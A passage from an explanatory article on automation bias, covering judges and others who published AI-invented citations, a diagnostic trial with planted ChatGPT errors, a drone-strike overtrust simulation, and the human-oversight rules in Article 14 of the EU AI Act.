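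In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit gave the case to another judge, citing "extraordinarily grave errors". It also threw out Wingate's later order limiting enforcement of the law, partly because, in its view, he had misread Supreme Court decisions. It imposed no sanction on him. The plaintiffs, who include a teachers' union, lost their protection, and the law can now take full effect, according to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026).

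Unpaid checking time and expensive databases can't explain the judges' errors, because judges don't bill clients and Wingate's chambers had Westlaw. Those problems could still contribute to lawyers' errors. A shortage of time is also possible in the judges' cases, since Wingate mentioned his "very busy docket", though not as an excuse. Delegation fits best, because in both cases someone junior used the AI and the judge was responsible for the result. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley says a lawyer couldn't excuse such errors by blaming a paralegal.

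Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft and attaches a printed copy of each cited case. Neals strengthened his review process and put his ban on AI in writing, although the intern had broken the spoken ban and a law school policy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) predicts that judges who delegate much of their work to clerks will not add such checks. It advises anyone who loses a case to check the decision for invented material, which is cheaper than an appeal.

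### Journalists, consultants and doctors

*Scientific American* reports that AI errors have also caught out journalists, software developers, academics and government consultants, some of whom knew the risk well. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of mostly non-existent books. Its freelance author told 404 Media that he normally checked what AI gave him but hadn't this time. Later that year the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, after a university researcher noticed that the report cited non-existent academic papers and misquoted a court judgment.

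These examples show that knowing about the risk is not enough, but, as with the court cases, nobody counts the articles and reports that people did check. An experiment can avoid that problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

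Doctors who saw the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw the planted errors scored 73.3%. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the bad advice lowered scores by about 23 points on each of them. The doctors must have resisted much of the bad advice, but their training did not protect them completely. The trial used written cases, not patients, and real tools are probably wrong less than half the time.

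Cao believes human review remains intact in clinical medicine because the danger to patients is serious enough to keep doctors checking. He cites the fact that doctors still review AI-written documents such as discharge summaries. This shows that doctors are involved, but not how many errors they catch.

### The drone-strike simulation

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to make imagined life-or-death decisions. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as containing enemies and half civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

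Researchers ran an experiment, first in a laboratory and then online, in which a robot told participants that it could be wrong. The participants never learned whether they themselves were right.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
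| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot disagreed at random with people who were right 72% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, it was wrong in about 72% of the disagreements. Participants still deferred to it in most of them.

The participants seem to have taken the task seriously, and Holbrook told Scientific American that "these people were really trying." The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and they were less willing to change their answer if they had first identified civilians.

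But the participants could not look at the mark again. Those who changed their answers had been less confident in them, and people who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often. Deferring to a robot makes sense for someone who is unsure and thinks the robot is usually right. The participants' mistake was to assume this robot was usually right without evidence of its accuracy. Lawyers can open the case, so the result applies more to jobs where the reviewer has nothing to check the AI against. The researchers also say they did not intend the task to model how the military identifies targets.

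These groups each lacked some of the causes that people suggest for the lawyers' failures:

| Group | Suggested causes that were missing | Difficulties that remained |
|---|---|---|
| The two judges and their staff | Unpaid checking time, costly databases | Delegation, possibly a shortage of time |
| Doctors in the trial | Ignorance of AI's faults, delegation | A 75-minute limit |
| Drone-strike participants | Delegation, a deadline | No way to check the answer |

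Errors got through in every group, so human review can fail without the causes that each group lacked. Any of those causes could still make failure more likely among lawyers.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias in its rules on human oversight. These rules, in Article 14, apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used to screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. High-risk systems also include tools that help judges research and interpret the law, but not those that lawyers use to write briefs.

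Most of the article's requirements fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must enable them to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of possible automation bias. The provider builds some safeguards into the system and may leave others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

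Awareness is the weakest of these safeguards. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically, and Lexis had warned Ellis to check his citations. A provider could go further by showing the source beside each claim, for example. It could also make reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's, but participants in the drone simulation did that and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. The deployer's duty to support its reviewers may be more useful if regulators interpret it to include giving them enough time.

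Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two qualified people have separately verified it, though the law allows exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved the match may assume that the checking is done, as the lawyers in *Lacey* did.

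### Which lessons apply outside law

A click on "approve" in a hospital or a bank, like a lawyer's signature, shows who is responsible for a decision, but not that they checked it. As *Lacey* and the Mississippi order show for lawyers, anyone there who learns of one AI error in a document should recheck all of it.

Other organisations can also measure how well their reviewers do. Williams thinks New York's legal institutions have used training, checklists and review duties as substitutes for evidence about how often AI tools fail. He describes good reliance in terms of how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. An organisation could estimate the second rate by planting errors, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. If a law firm planted 50 false citations in internal drafts and its reviewers caught 30, it would learn that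 they miss about 40% of false citations.

Some of the best remedies for false citations depend on features of legal work. A lawyer can check citations one by one, attach a copy of each case and leave out any that can't be found. A bank that uses AI to predict whether a loan applicant will default can check the facts behind the prediction, but it will wait months to learn whether the prediction was right, and will never find out if it refuses the loan. Opposing lawyers can also catch false citations, because they see the filing and have a reason to challenge it. A job applicant rejected on an AI system's advice has a reason to challenge it too, but usually sees only the rejection.

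Lawyers lose much of their advantage when the AI leaves something out, because they can find the omission only by redoing the research. Williams cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings ignore appeals court decisions that control the case. A doctor would likewise have to go back to the full medical record to find an allergy that an AI summary omitted.
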